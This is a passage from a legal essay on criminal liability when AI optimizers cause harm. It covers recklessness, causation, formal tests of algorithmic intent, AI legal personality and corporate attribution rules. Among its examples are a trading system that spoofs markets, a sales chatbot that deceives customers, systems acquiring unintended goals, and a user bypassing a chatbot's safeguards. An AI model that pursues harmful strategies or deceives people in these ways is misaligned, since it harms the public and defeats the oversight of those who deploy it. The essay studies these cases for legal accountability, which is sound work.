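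Warnings can also help show that a developer knew of a risk. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests that prosecutors could use internal tests and audits to show which crimes a developer knew its system might commit. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that developers cannot claim ignorance of risks that their own system's logs identified. That goes too far for recklessness if nobody read the logs, because an unread warning shows only what the company could have known. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives a clearer case, in which a company runs a system despite having clear evidence that it is unreliable. Earlier incidents and warnings would also matter in any prosecution over the 2026 intrusions by AI agents.

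A drawback of relying on warnings is that companies that test their systems will have received more of them than companies that don't. Wilful blindness only partly addresses this, because it covers only people who deliberately avoid the truth. Simons considers extending recklessness to anyone who was unaware of a risk for a seriously culpable reason, such as not caring about it. The law already does something similar with drunk defendants, but he warns that a wider rule would be vague and might punish people for bad character.

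Requiring awareness of the type of harm seems the best of these approaches. It follows the wording of the Code and does not let developers escape liability merely because the strategy was new.

### When an unforeseen choice breaks the chain of causation

For crimes such as manslaughter, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused the result. The prosecutor can usually show easily that the harm would not have happened if the company had not deployed the system. It is harder to show that the result was close enough to what the defendant foresaw and not too remote.

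Under section 263 of the Delaware Code, a defendant is generally not liable for a result outside the risk that he was aware of, if he was reckless, or should have been aware of, if he was negligent. There are exceptions where only the victim or the property was different, the expected harm would have been worse, or the actual harm was of the same kind and not too remote or accidental. Most states rejected the Model Penal Code's provision on causation, so this exact test is far from universal.

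Suppose a company rewards its warehouse robots for speed, knowing that they might run into workers. It does not help the company if a robot hits a visitor instead, or if the robots learn to take a short cut that no one had thought of and hit someone there, because the harm is still a collision. But if robots on the new route wear through a cable and start a fire in the building next door, the harm is of a different kind, and the company has a much better defence.

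Another person's decision can also break the chain of causation. Under section 702-216 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the result must not be too dependent on another's conduct. An AI system is not legally a person, so its "choice" to adopt a strategy should not count as someone else's decision. Coco cites scholars who think that a system's autonomy does not necessarily break the chain, because people define how it functions. But Krook says that if a user deliberately bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, the developer could blame that person for the crime.

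Sachoulidou is more cautious. She thinks that a system's unpredictability can break the chain of causation, and that convicting someone anyway to avoid leaving a crime unpunished would violate the principle that punishment requires guilt.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to Krook's summary, Matthias argues that manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products. But a learning machine can act in ways its manufacturer cannot predict or control, and it is hard to hold people responsible for what they do not control. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what the machines do.

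Krook considers five scenarios with four parties each and finds that only one of the twenty parties is clearly liable, a user who wants the crime committed. Ten others might be liable, depending on their state of mind, and nine would not be. These figures exaggerate the gap in liability, because one of the four parties is always the AI agent, which cannot be guilty of anything.

One reply to Matthias is that people who deploy a system they cannot predict are answerable for doing so. Even if they cannot control what the system selects, they decide whether to use it, how much power to give it and when to stop it. Matthias himself assumes that society could decide to do without such machines, and if so, a company could too. Courts already apply a similar idea to intoxication. They usually treat a drunk person as reckless, even if he was unable to notice the risk, because he got himself into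 that state.

This reply justifies blaming people for taking a risk, but not for choosing the harm that followed. It therefore supports liability for recklessness or negligence, but does little for crimes such as fraud that require a more culpable state of mind. The reply also fails if deploying the system was reasonable. Sachoulidou accepts that a gap may then remain, since criminal law is not supposed to cover every harm. She makes an exception for a supervisor who has a legal duty to monitor what a system is learning and to interrupt it when it becomes dangerous. However, she doubts that this would help unless the supervisor has actual control over what happens next.

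### Permissible risk and endangerment offences

European criminal lawyers have a doctrine called permissible risk for useful but dangerous activities. Cars and nuclear plants cause some harm even when everyone takes proper care, and the law allows them because of their benefits. A person who takes the required precautions is not criminally liable for the harm that remains. Applied to AI, the doctrine would protect a developer who followed the state of the art but whose system still found a harmful strategy.

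Sachoulidou emphasises that victims might have to tolerate some harms without redress. She also thinks that legislators will struggle to set an acceptable level of risk while the technology is new and changing quickly. Private companies help to write the technical standards that define proper care, and they may prefer standards that are cheap to meet. The permission should therefore end once it becomes clear that the precautions do not work. She suggests that manufacturers could have a duty to monitor their systems after sale, especially if they continue to update them.

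Legislators could instead create endangerment offences, which punish someone for creating a danger whether or not any harm follows. Sachoulidou's example is releasing a system with unlimited possibilities for learning and insufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the release caused a particular injury, so the system's unpredictability would matter much less. But she worries that such offences could discourage people from developing systems that learn, and that legislators might criminalise too much. Most EU countries do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise to write good offences. The EU also has only limited powers to harmonise criminal law.

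Existing endangerment offences would not cover most commercial optimizers. According to *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the Model Penal Code has a general offence of reckless endangerment, but it covers only the risk of serious physical injury. English law punishes only specific kinds of endangerment. Neither has a general offence of endangering property, and neither normally punishes someone who makes a statement that might be false but turns out to be true.

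Italy has created an endangerment offence for AI. NT+ Diritto reports that a decree amending the criminal code took effect on 30 September 2026. According to noze's guide to the reforms, the new Article 437-bis punishes failing to adopt technical or human-oversight safety measures in high-risk AI systems, or unlawfully altering them, if this creates a concrete danger to life or certain other interests. Il Sole 24 Ore reported at the draft stage that companies could also be liable.

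The Italian offence combines the two approaches, since a developer who takes the proper safety measures does not commit it. It is narrower than Sachoulidou's example, because prosecutors must prove that a concrete danger arose. It also covers only high-risk systems, a category in EU law that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A system that chooses waste contractors by price would probably not count as high-risk.

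### The haulier's manager and the missing price check

If the manager in version B of the haulage example understood the analyst's warning about the price, he was aware of a risk that the contractors were breaking the law. He did not need to know which loads they would dump or where. The risk was substantial because such a price has few innocent explanations.

He would find the risk hard to justify, since the clean-up cost far more than the haulier saved. He could have asked to see the contractors' permits or set a minimum price. A jury could reasonably find him reckless under the Code, and more easily under *R v G*, which does not require a gross departure.

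That does not necessarily make him guilty of a crime. Recklessness is not enough for the English offence of knowingly permitting an unlawful deposit. If he were charged with causing pollution or injury, he could argue that the contractors' decision to dump the waste broke the chain of causation.

In version A, nobody compares the prices, so nobody is reckless unless someone noticed the danger in another way. The haulier's managers could still be criminally negligent. The price they paid had fallen by more than a third, in an industry where illegal dumping is common, and they had given the system no goal except low cost. Missing these warning signs could be a gross failure if other hauliers routinely check prices and permits, but would look more like an ordinary mistake if prices often vary this much. The reasoning in *Rose* would only partly help the managers, because they already had the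 invoices showing the fall in price. A prosecutor would still need an offence for which negligence is enough.

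## Whether the system's own aims can count as intent

Because a person's state of mind is often hard to prove, some computer scientists and lawyers have tried to define intent so that the optimizer itself can have it. Such a definition would matter most for offences in which the intent makes the act wrong. For example, traders often cancel orders, and they commit spoofing only if they intended to cancel the orders when they placed them. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that certain laws become unenforceable if nobody is willing to identify intent in an algorithm.

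### Definitions for algorithms

Ashton's earlier definitions follow criminal law. On his account, a system directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause it, and was aiming at it. The system also intends any steps necessary to achieve its aim. If a video platform's system has to make people angry to keep them watching, and does so, it intends to make them angry.

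The last condition is the difficult one, because "aiming" is no clearer than "intending". Ashton suggests asking whether the system would have acted differently if its action could not have produced the result. If so, it was aiming at the result.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already expressed a similar idea mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe a situation with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. They assume that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by probability.

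Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted this account to machine learning. Leaving out a refinement for chance events, their definition is that a system following policy π intends the outcomes O if there is a set of outcomes Y, which includes O, and an alternative policy π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the same condition.

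The left side is the system's expected utility (EU) from its actual policy. The right side is its expected utility from doing something else if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. If the right side is at least as large, the system no longer has a reason to prefer its actual policy, so it must have chosen that policy to bring about Y. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends them to grow.

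The condition about smaller parts of Y excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to receive the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend the car's destruction.

The refinement for chance events corrects a flaw in the 2018 definition. Suppose that a recommendation system scores points while people watch, and that some of them fall asleep with the app running. According to Ward and colleagues, the 2018 definition implies that the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep. That outcome scores best, but the system cannot influence whether people fall asleep. The 2024 definition counts only the viewing that the system's choices cause.

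### A test with numbers

A simpler version of the test, close to the one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give informally, removes the effect and asks whether the system would still act in the same way. Suppose that a trading system can either place large orders and cancel them, or trade normally. An expert lets it learn again in a simulated market where cancelled orders have no effect on the price. Its earnings are as follows:

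| Strategy | Cancelled orders move the price | Cancelled orders do not move the price |
|---|---|---|
| Placing and cancelling large orders | 10 | 2 |
| Ordinary trading | 6 | 6 |

In the real market, the system places and cancels orders because doing so earns 10, while ordinary trading earns 6. In the simulated market, where its orders don't move the price, it switches to ordinary trading. Moving the price is therefore its means of making money, even if nobody mentioned prices to it.

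The formal definition gives the same result, but it adds the effect to the alternative strategy instead of removing it from the actual one. If the price moved anyway and this raised the earnings from ordinary trading by at least 4, to 10 or more, the system would have no reason to place the large orders.

The simple version of the test fails when a strategy works in two ways. Suppose the cancelled orders also slow down rivals' software, each effect is worth 5, and the strategy earns 12 in total. Without either effect, it would still earn 7, which is more than the 6 the system would earn by switching. The system would therefore carry on, and under the test neither effect would count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and would have planted it for either death alone. They solve the problem by considering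 the effects together. With both removed, the strategy would earn 2 and the system would switch.

The result also depends on the system's alternatives. If its only other choice were to stop trading and earn nothing, it would keep placing the orders to earn 2, and the simple test would no longer show that it meant to move the price. An expert therefore has to justify the alternatives used for comparison as well as the arithmetic.

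Another difficulty is how to divide events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only one variable for both, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about the right one. In a trial, each side could hire an expert to present a model that supports its case.

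### The haulage system

To test whether the haulage system aimed at dumping, an expert would keep the contractors' rate at $55 a tonne but suppose they had found a cheap and lawful way to treat the waste. The system would still choose them because its score depends only on the price, so dumping was not its aim.

When the expert removes the dumping, holding the contractors' rate fixed seems more accurate than letting it rise. The contractor quotes a price before it collects the load, and what it does with the load afterwards doesn't affect the system's score. A prosecutor might object that the rate is low only because the contractors dump. Lawful treatment costs at least $70, so if the expert let the rate rise accordingly, the system might choose someone else, and dumping would look like its means.

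The test therefore separates aims and means from side effects, but it does not show whether anyone is to blame for a side effect. Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car in Ward and colleagues' sense, but he knew that he would, so under the *Model Penal Code* he destroyed it knowingly. Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent to cover side effects that the system predicts with near certainty. It excludes results that the system was trying to prevent, such as a patient's death during a risky operation by a robot surgeon. Even this wider definition would not cover the haulage system, because only 4 percent of loads were dumped and the system had no information about where any load went.

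That last point is a serious weakness in using these definitions to judge companies. A system cannot intend a harm it cannot detect, so a company that gives its system no data about harm will always pass the test. A trading system that tracks how others react to its orders is more likely to be found to have harmful aims than a purchasing system that nobody connected to the register of waste permits. The haulier should therefore get no credit for the finding that its system did not aim at dumping.

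### Testing real systems

An expert can put software back in the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human defendant. Ward and colleagues propose arranging for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, and observing whether the system changes its behaviour. A change would be evidence that the system intended the outcome.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the system carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming for the coin. Anyone who had watched it only during training would have thought it was aiming for the coin. Another system, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

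The paper also tests the method on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin instead. This change suggests that the model's first answer was intended to get the user help.

The method can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On the first explanation, the model did not intend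 to teach anyone to make explosives, while on the second it may have. A court would need to know how often such ambiguities arise, which a few demonstrations cannot establish.

### Systems that do not plan ahead

These definitions fit best when a system predicts the results of its actions. Many reinforcement-learning systems are "model-free", meaning that they don't make such predictions. Once trained, they look up the action their policy gives for the current situation.

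Ashton and Franklin compare this with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking), as opposed to System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking). They acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems.

Ashton and Franklin also consider a comparison with automatism, a criminal defence for people who act without awareness, for example while asleep. If a model-free learner is like a sleepwalker, perhaps it cannot act intentionally. But they think fast thinking is closer to provocation, where someone momentarily loses self-control, and provocation only reduces a person's guilt, typically in murder cases. People also do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free learner can have intent, provided it is considered together with the environment in which it learned.

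The comparison with sleepwalking seems weak. Training selects a policy because it scored well, whereas a sleepwalker's movements need not serve any goal. The sleepwalking defence also exists to protect a defendant, and the people who chose the objective and released the system did so consciously.

The counterfactual test can mislead when a trading system has stopped learning. Such a system may keep placing and cancelling orders after they have stopped moving the price, because it cannot adjust. This would not prove that it had never aimed to move the price. The expert therefore has to let it learn again under the changed conditions, but the other side can then argue that the retrained system is no longer the one that caused the harm.

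### Punishing the system

Even if a system meets one of these definitions, nobody can prosecute it today. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would allow such prosecutions. Abbott and Sarch quote his view that criminal liability can apply to any entity, "human, corporate or AI", that meets all the requirements of an offence. He sees no important legal difference between punishing a company and punishing an AI system.

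Abbott and Sarch, who take the idea more seriously than most critics do, suggest that a court could adapt the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention and ask whether the system was guiding its behaviour to make the harm more likely. Under this test, a self-driving car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it watched for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly. A court could find that the car knew a fact if the car consistently acted as though the fact were practically certain and changed its plans when it learned otherwise.

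Abbott and Sarch also answer the objection that a system's guilt can always be traced to people. To make that true, legislators would have to criminalise every lapse of attention and small misjudgement by a developer, and the police would have to search companies for them. Abbott and Sarch think a good legal system would leave such lapses alone, even if no individual is then guilty of some harms. Punishing the system could then express society's condemnation and give developers and owners a reason to prevent similar harm.

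But they reject the proposal because of its drawbacks. Courts would need a new legal fiction of machine intent and expensive expert evidence to apply it. Destroying or restricting a system could hurt an owner who had done nothing wrong. Convicting systems could also encourage people to think of them as human and trust them too much.

Abbott and Sarch would instead have the law designate a Responsible Person for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there were no owner, or the user if nobody could identify a developer. The Responsible Person would have a duty to supervise the system and would commit an offence by negligently or recklessly failing to do so. This would make clear whom to investigate but would not solve the hardest cases, since a supervisor who took proper care would have breached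 no duty. Strict criminal liability would cover those cases, but Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about it.

### Using its aims as evidence against people

*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes that courts examine how a system works only as a way to judge the people behind it. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the system to human choices. They contrast it with corporate legal personality, which can shield the people inside a company.

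A court would treat the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. For example, if a developer rewards a system specifically for getting around copyright protection, the reward is direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. An instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" would point towards recklessness or negligence. The court would then work out how developers, deployers, users and the system itself contributed to the harm.

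This approach needs no new kind of defendant, and the evidence is often available in code, logs and test results. It works well for goals that people wrote down but is less reliable for goals that a system acquired in training, which may be very different from what anyone wanted. The trading system's owner, for example, asked only for profit. That the system made its money by moving the price is weak evidence of the owner's intent unless someone saw that result, or something like it, and kept the system running.

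The paper's treatment of knowledge raises a similar problem. The paper suggests that developers who train a system on data reflecting known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. But large language models learn from much of the public internet, which describes almost every known risk. If the training data counted as the developer's knowledge, the requirement of knowledge would mean very little. Like unread logs, the data show only what the developer could have known, which may be enough for negligence but not for knowledge.

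With that limit, this proposal seems the most useful for criminal cases. A counterfactual test can show that a harmful strategy was not an accident, and a prosecutor can then ask who received the results and what they did next.

### Ignoring its mind

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think courts should not look for intent in AI systems. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that present systems do not have intentions as people do, and that companies could escape liability by using AI if liability depended on intention. They also argue that replacing an employee with a program should not lower a company's duty of care. They therefore propose objective standards. A court could ask whether those who designed and deployed the system took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or it could treat the system as intending the reasonably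 foreseeable consequences of its actions.

In the haulier's case, this approach avoids the argument over causal models, because the court would ask only whether a careful company would have checked the rate.

Objective standards are less suitable for offences where only the intent is wrong. Ashton and Franklin give the example of competition laws that prohibit conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. A reasonable company may cut its prices or cancel its orders, so a rule against doing so unreasonably would need another way to separate lawful from unlawful conduct. Legislators could write such a test, perhaps based on the conduct's effect on the market, but that would create a different offence and might catch honest traders.

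Presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts has also worked poorly in criminal law. English courts applied a similar presumption to human defendants after *DPP v Smith* (1961), but the law soon changed back. An objective standard can also be too broad. Abbott and Sarch reject a general crime of developing systems that foreseeably create a risk of any serious harm, because most early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty of it. These objections are much weaker in civil law, where people already pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

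### Giving it legal personality

*AI and the Law*, the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, without recommending it. The Commission doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify such a radical step, but thinks it worth discussing because the technology is changing quickly. A system with legal personality could own money and be sued. It could also be prosecuted, so Hallevy's proposal depends on giving AI systems some form of legal personality.

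Legal personality does not have to include all the rights of a human being. Companies can own property and make contracts but cannot vote or marry, and Abbott and Sarch point out that an AI system's personality could consist only of duties. *Operational Agency* describes a proposal to treat advanced systems like limited companies. The systems would have to carry insurance for their victims, and their creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

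The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission did not adopt it. Critics fear that developers and deployers would use such a "person" to avoid liability. Nobody could imprison it, and it might own nothing except what its creators gave it. Abbott and Sarch also worry that it would gradually acquire rights, as American companies have done. In *Citizens United* (2010), for example, the US Supreme Court limited the government's power to restrict companies' political spending.

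Roman law shows that a fund for paying debts does not require legal personality. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. As *Operational Agency* explains, the master was then liable for the slave's business debts up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction.

The haulage example shows why the critics' concern about money is serious. Suppose the disposal system were a legal person and the haulier had given it $50,000. The clean-up cost $200,000, so if only the system were liable, $150,000 would remain unpaid. Compulsory insurance could cover the difference, but legislators could just as easily require the haulier to buy it.

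## Criminal liability of the company

Unlike an AI system, a company has legal personality, so prosecutors can charge it and courts can fine it. But a company cannot intend or know anything the way a human can, so courts rely on attribution rules. Most of these rules start from what a person did or knew, which makes them hard to apply if the company has given that person's job to an optimizer.

### One guilty employee

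Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his job and at least partly for its benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The employee need not be senior, and according to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the rule applies even if he acted mainly for himself.

The Supreme Court approved this approach in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Railroads had to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the same. The New York Central's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, but its traffic managers privately agreed to a five-cent rebate to help a Detroit dealer, who might otherwise have used ships. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the railroad. He had to pay $6,000. The railroad had to pay $108,000,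 or $18,000 for each of six counts, one of which involved a rebate of $1,524.99.

The railroad argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who had not authorised any crime. The Court saw no good reason why a company should not answer for the knowledge and purposes of agents who were using the authority it had given them. It also reasoned that the laws against rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment, because the railroads benefited from the rebates. Congress had written this attribution rule into the rebate statute, and federal courts later extended it to crimes generally.

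Suppose the railroad had replaced its traffic managers with an optimizer, which learned to keep large customers by sending them secret rebates. The railroad would have gained just as much, but unless an employee noticed, nobody would have had guilty knowledge or purpose that a court could attribute to the company. *Operational Agency* gives a real example of this gap, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

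What employees know about an optimizer's conduct still counts against the company, even if the employee is a junior engineer who reads its logs. This gives the company a reason to prefer that no engineer reads them. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* argues that *respondeat superior* generally discourages companies from letting employees learn too much. Optimizers make it easier to keep employees ignorant, because a company that uses people to carry out a harmful strategy can hardly keep them all from knowing what they are doing.

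### Adding up what employees know

Some US courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena.

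The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The bank appealed, arguing that these instructions allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal judges replied that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

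To convict, the prosecution had to prove not only pooled knowledge but also, separately, that the failure to report was wilful. It could do this by showing either that an employee acted wilfully or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Freeman Law's *The Collective Knowledge Doctrine Generally* explains that a prosecutor cannot combine several employees' states of mind into an intent that none of them had. The doctrine was also easy to adopt in this case because there was strong evidence of individual knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer".

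Commentators disagree about how well established the collective knowledge doctrine is. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted but sparingly used, while Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says it is far from universally accepted. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in 2010 in a civil case about false claims for government money, objecting to proving a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (Crowell & Moring, *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010).

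The doctrine could matter in version A of the haulage example, in which nobody compares the contractors' rate with the lawful minimum. Suppose a clerk knows that the contractors charge $55 a tonne, and a colleague in another office knows that lawful treatment costs at least $70. A court that pooled their knowledge would find that the haulier knew both figures. It is less clear that the haulier would also know that the contractors are breaking the law, as the figures suggest. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* warns that an infinite number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, and that a company credited with all of them would be "logically omniscient". The doctrine also does not cover facts that appear only in the optimizer's data, since no employee knows them.

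Many large cases end before a court decides such questions. *Corporate Criminal Minds* describes the investigation of General Motors, which admitted in 2015 that it had hidden a fatal flaw in its ignition switches. It forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge and drop it if the company complies. When critics asked why no individual faced charges, the prosecutor replied that criminal intent can be hard to prove. A company whose optimizer had caused serious harm might also prefer to settle, even if the prosecution's case on attribution was weak.

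### The directing mind and the senior manager

Companies used to be much harder to convict under English law. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because its manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, since he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, Bant (2022) lists who might be part of it: the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers, agents and delegates. The rule favoured large companies, whose directors are seldom involved in daily operations.

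Parliament has since relaxed the test for attributing crimes to a company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable for certain economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, if a senior manager committed them within his actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this test to every offence from 29 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) also notes that a person's real influence matters more than his job title.

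This is harsher than the American rule in one respect, because the crime need not be meant to benefit the company. A company could even be guilty of a fraud against itself. Nor is it a defence that the company took reasonable precautions, as Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250*. As of May 2026, Slaughter and May could find no prosecution under the 2023 version of the test, so its boundaries remain uncertain.

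An optimizer that chooses every contractor for a haulier arguably plays a significant role in a substantial part of the business, but it cannot be a senior manager, who must be an individual and must have committed an offence. The senior manager test would cover a head of operations who knowingly let a harmful strategy continue, but not a case in which only a junior engineer knew about the strategy. In the United States, that engineer's knowledge could count as the company's.

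### Failure to prevent fraud

The English offence of failing to prevent fraud avoids the question of attribution. According to Watson Farley & Williams, the offence was created by section 199 of the 2023 Act and took effect in September 2025. It applies to large organisations, which meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The prosecutor must prove that a person associated with the organisation committed one of the listed fraud offences, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The offence does not require any manager to have known of the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

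Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and others who perform services for the organisation or on its behalf. An AI system such as a sales chatbot is very unlikely to count, even though it performs services in the everyday sense, because a "person" in an English statute is a human being or a body such as a company. Even if a court read the word more broadly, the chatbot would have to commit fraud, which requires dishonesty and an intention to cause a gain or loss. Its false statements alone would therefore not make the company guilty.

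The company could still be guilty because of how an employee dealt with the system. If an engineer discovers that the chatbot gives customers false information and dishonestly keeps it running to protect the company's sales, he may be guilty of fraud. However junior he is, the company would then be guilty too unless it could show that its procedures were reasonable. An outside firm that runs the chatbot on the company's behalf could also be an associated person, but a supplier that only sells the company the software probably would not be.

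Home Office guidance groups reasonable procedures under six headings: commitment by senior management, risk assessment, proportionate precautions, due diligence, communication and monitoring. For a sales optimizer, reasonable procedures would probably include testing what it tells customers when the truth would lose a sale, checking samples of its messages after release, and giving someone the authority to switch it off. A company should also review how it pays the people who supervise the system, since an engineer whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to overlook false claims.

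Unlike *respondeat superior*, the offence in section 199 gives companies a reason to inspect their systems. Careful checking may be a defence, but a company cannot rely on its managers' ignorance of the fraud. A person must still commit the fraud, so the company is not liable under section 199 if a system deceives customers without anyone noticing.

### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to look at the company as an organisation. For an offence that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can rely on the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or prove that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" or failed to maintain one that required compliance. Culture here includes policies, rules and ordinary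 practices as well as attitudes.

For offences of negligence, a court can add together the conduct of several employees, even if no single employee was negligent. It can also consider whether the company supervised its activities properly and had adequate ways of passing on information.

Rules that base liability on a company's culture suit optimizers better than a search for one guilty employee. The objectives a company sets and the tests it skips are part of its ordinary practice, and a prosecutor could use them as evidence of its culture. For example, a prosecutor could argue that a company tolerated deception if it regularly released sales systems without checking their claims and ignored complaints about them.

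The Code attributes a prohibited act to the company if an employee, agent or officer performed it, but a defence lawyer could still argue that no person sent the chatbot's messages. The prosecutor would reply that the staff who deployed the chatbot were using it as a tool. Many federal statutes also replace the Code's approach with an older rule, which requires a single officer, employee or agent to have had the necessary state of mind. Prosecutors have seldom relied on the culture provisions, so there is little case law on these points.

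### Reading intent from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, would not require a guilty individual for a company to be liable. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company reveals its intentions and knowledge through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. She calls this theory systems intentionality.

Bant's main illustration is a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, whether he beats the eggs by hand, uses a food processor or relies on a helper who privately hopes the cake will fail. If he produces pancakes instead, he can say he made a mistake. But if he keeps making pancakes without changing his method, the natural conclusion is that he is following a pancake recipe. Bant would require a company to prove that a harmful result was a mistake, because complicated systems rarely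 run smoothly by accident.

Australian courts have reasoned in a similar way about colleges that relied on a government loan scheme. The government paid the fees directly to the college, and the student owed the government the money. Bant describes one such college, Empower, which paid outside agents a commission for each student they enrolled and gave them no training in consumer law. The regulator did not allege that any Empower officer knew of a specific act of misconduct by an agent, but the judge still held that the college's enrolment system was unconscionable. Empower's approach resembled training an optimizer, because it rewarded enrolments, imposed few constraints and left others to find the methods. Unlike an optimizer, however, the agents were people who could be dishonest themselves.

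A similar case reached the High Court of Australia in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College had two controls that protected people who were unsuited to the course or whom recruiters had enrolled without their understanding. About half of its students withdrew before they became liable for the fees. In September 2015 the college removed the controls, and its income rose sharply. According to the court's summary, which also covers the linked appeal *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the controls had reduced known risks, including misconduct by agents. The court held that removing the controls was unconscionable.

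Justice Gordon reasoned that companies "think" and act through systems, and that the college, through its system, pursued profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman accepted that the college might not have wanted its agents to behave badly, but found that it had chosen misconduct or unsuitable enrolments as a way to make money. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts two other judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning. He also sees signs of similar reasoning in English cases about whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiaries.

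All of these are civil cases, and unconscionable conduct is not a criminal standard. The High Court also held an individual liable, Wills, who was the college's acting chief executive for part of the period and knew the essential facts. *Productivity Partners* therefore gives judges a way to describe a company's intention, but it does not show that they would convict a company of a serious crime when no individual was at fault.

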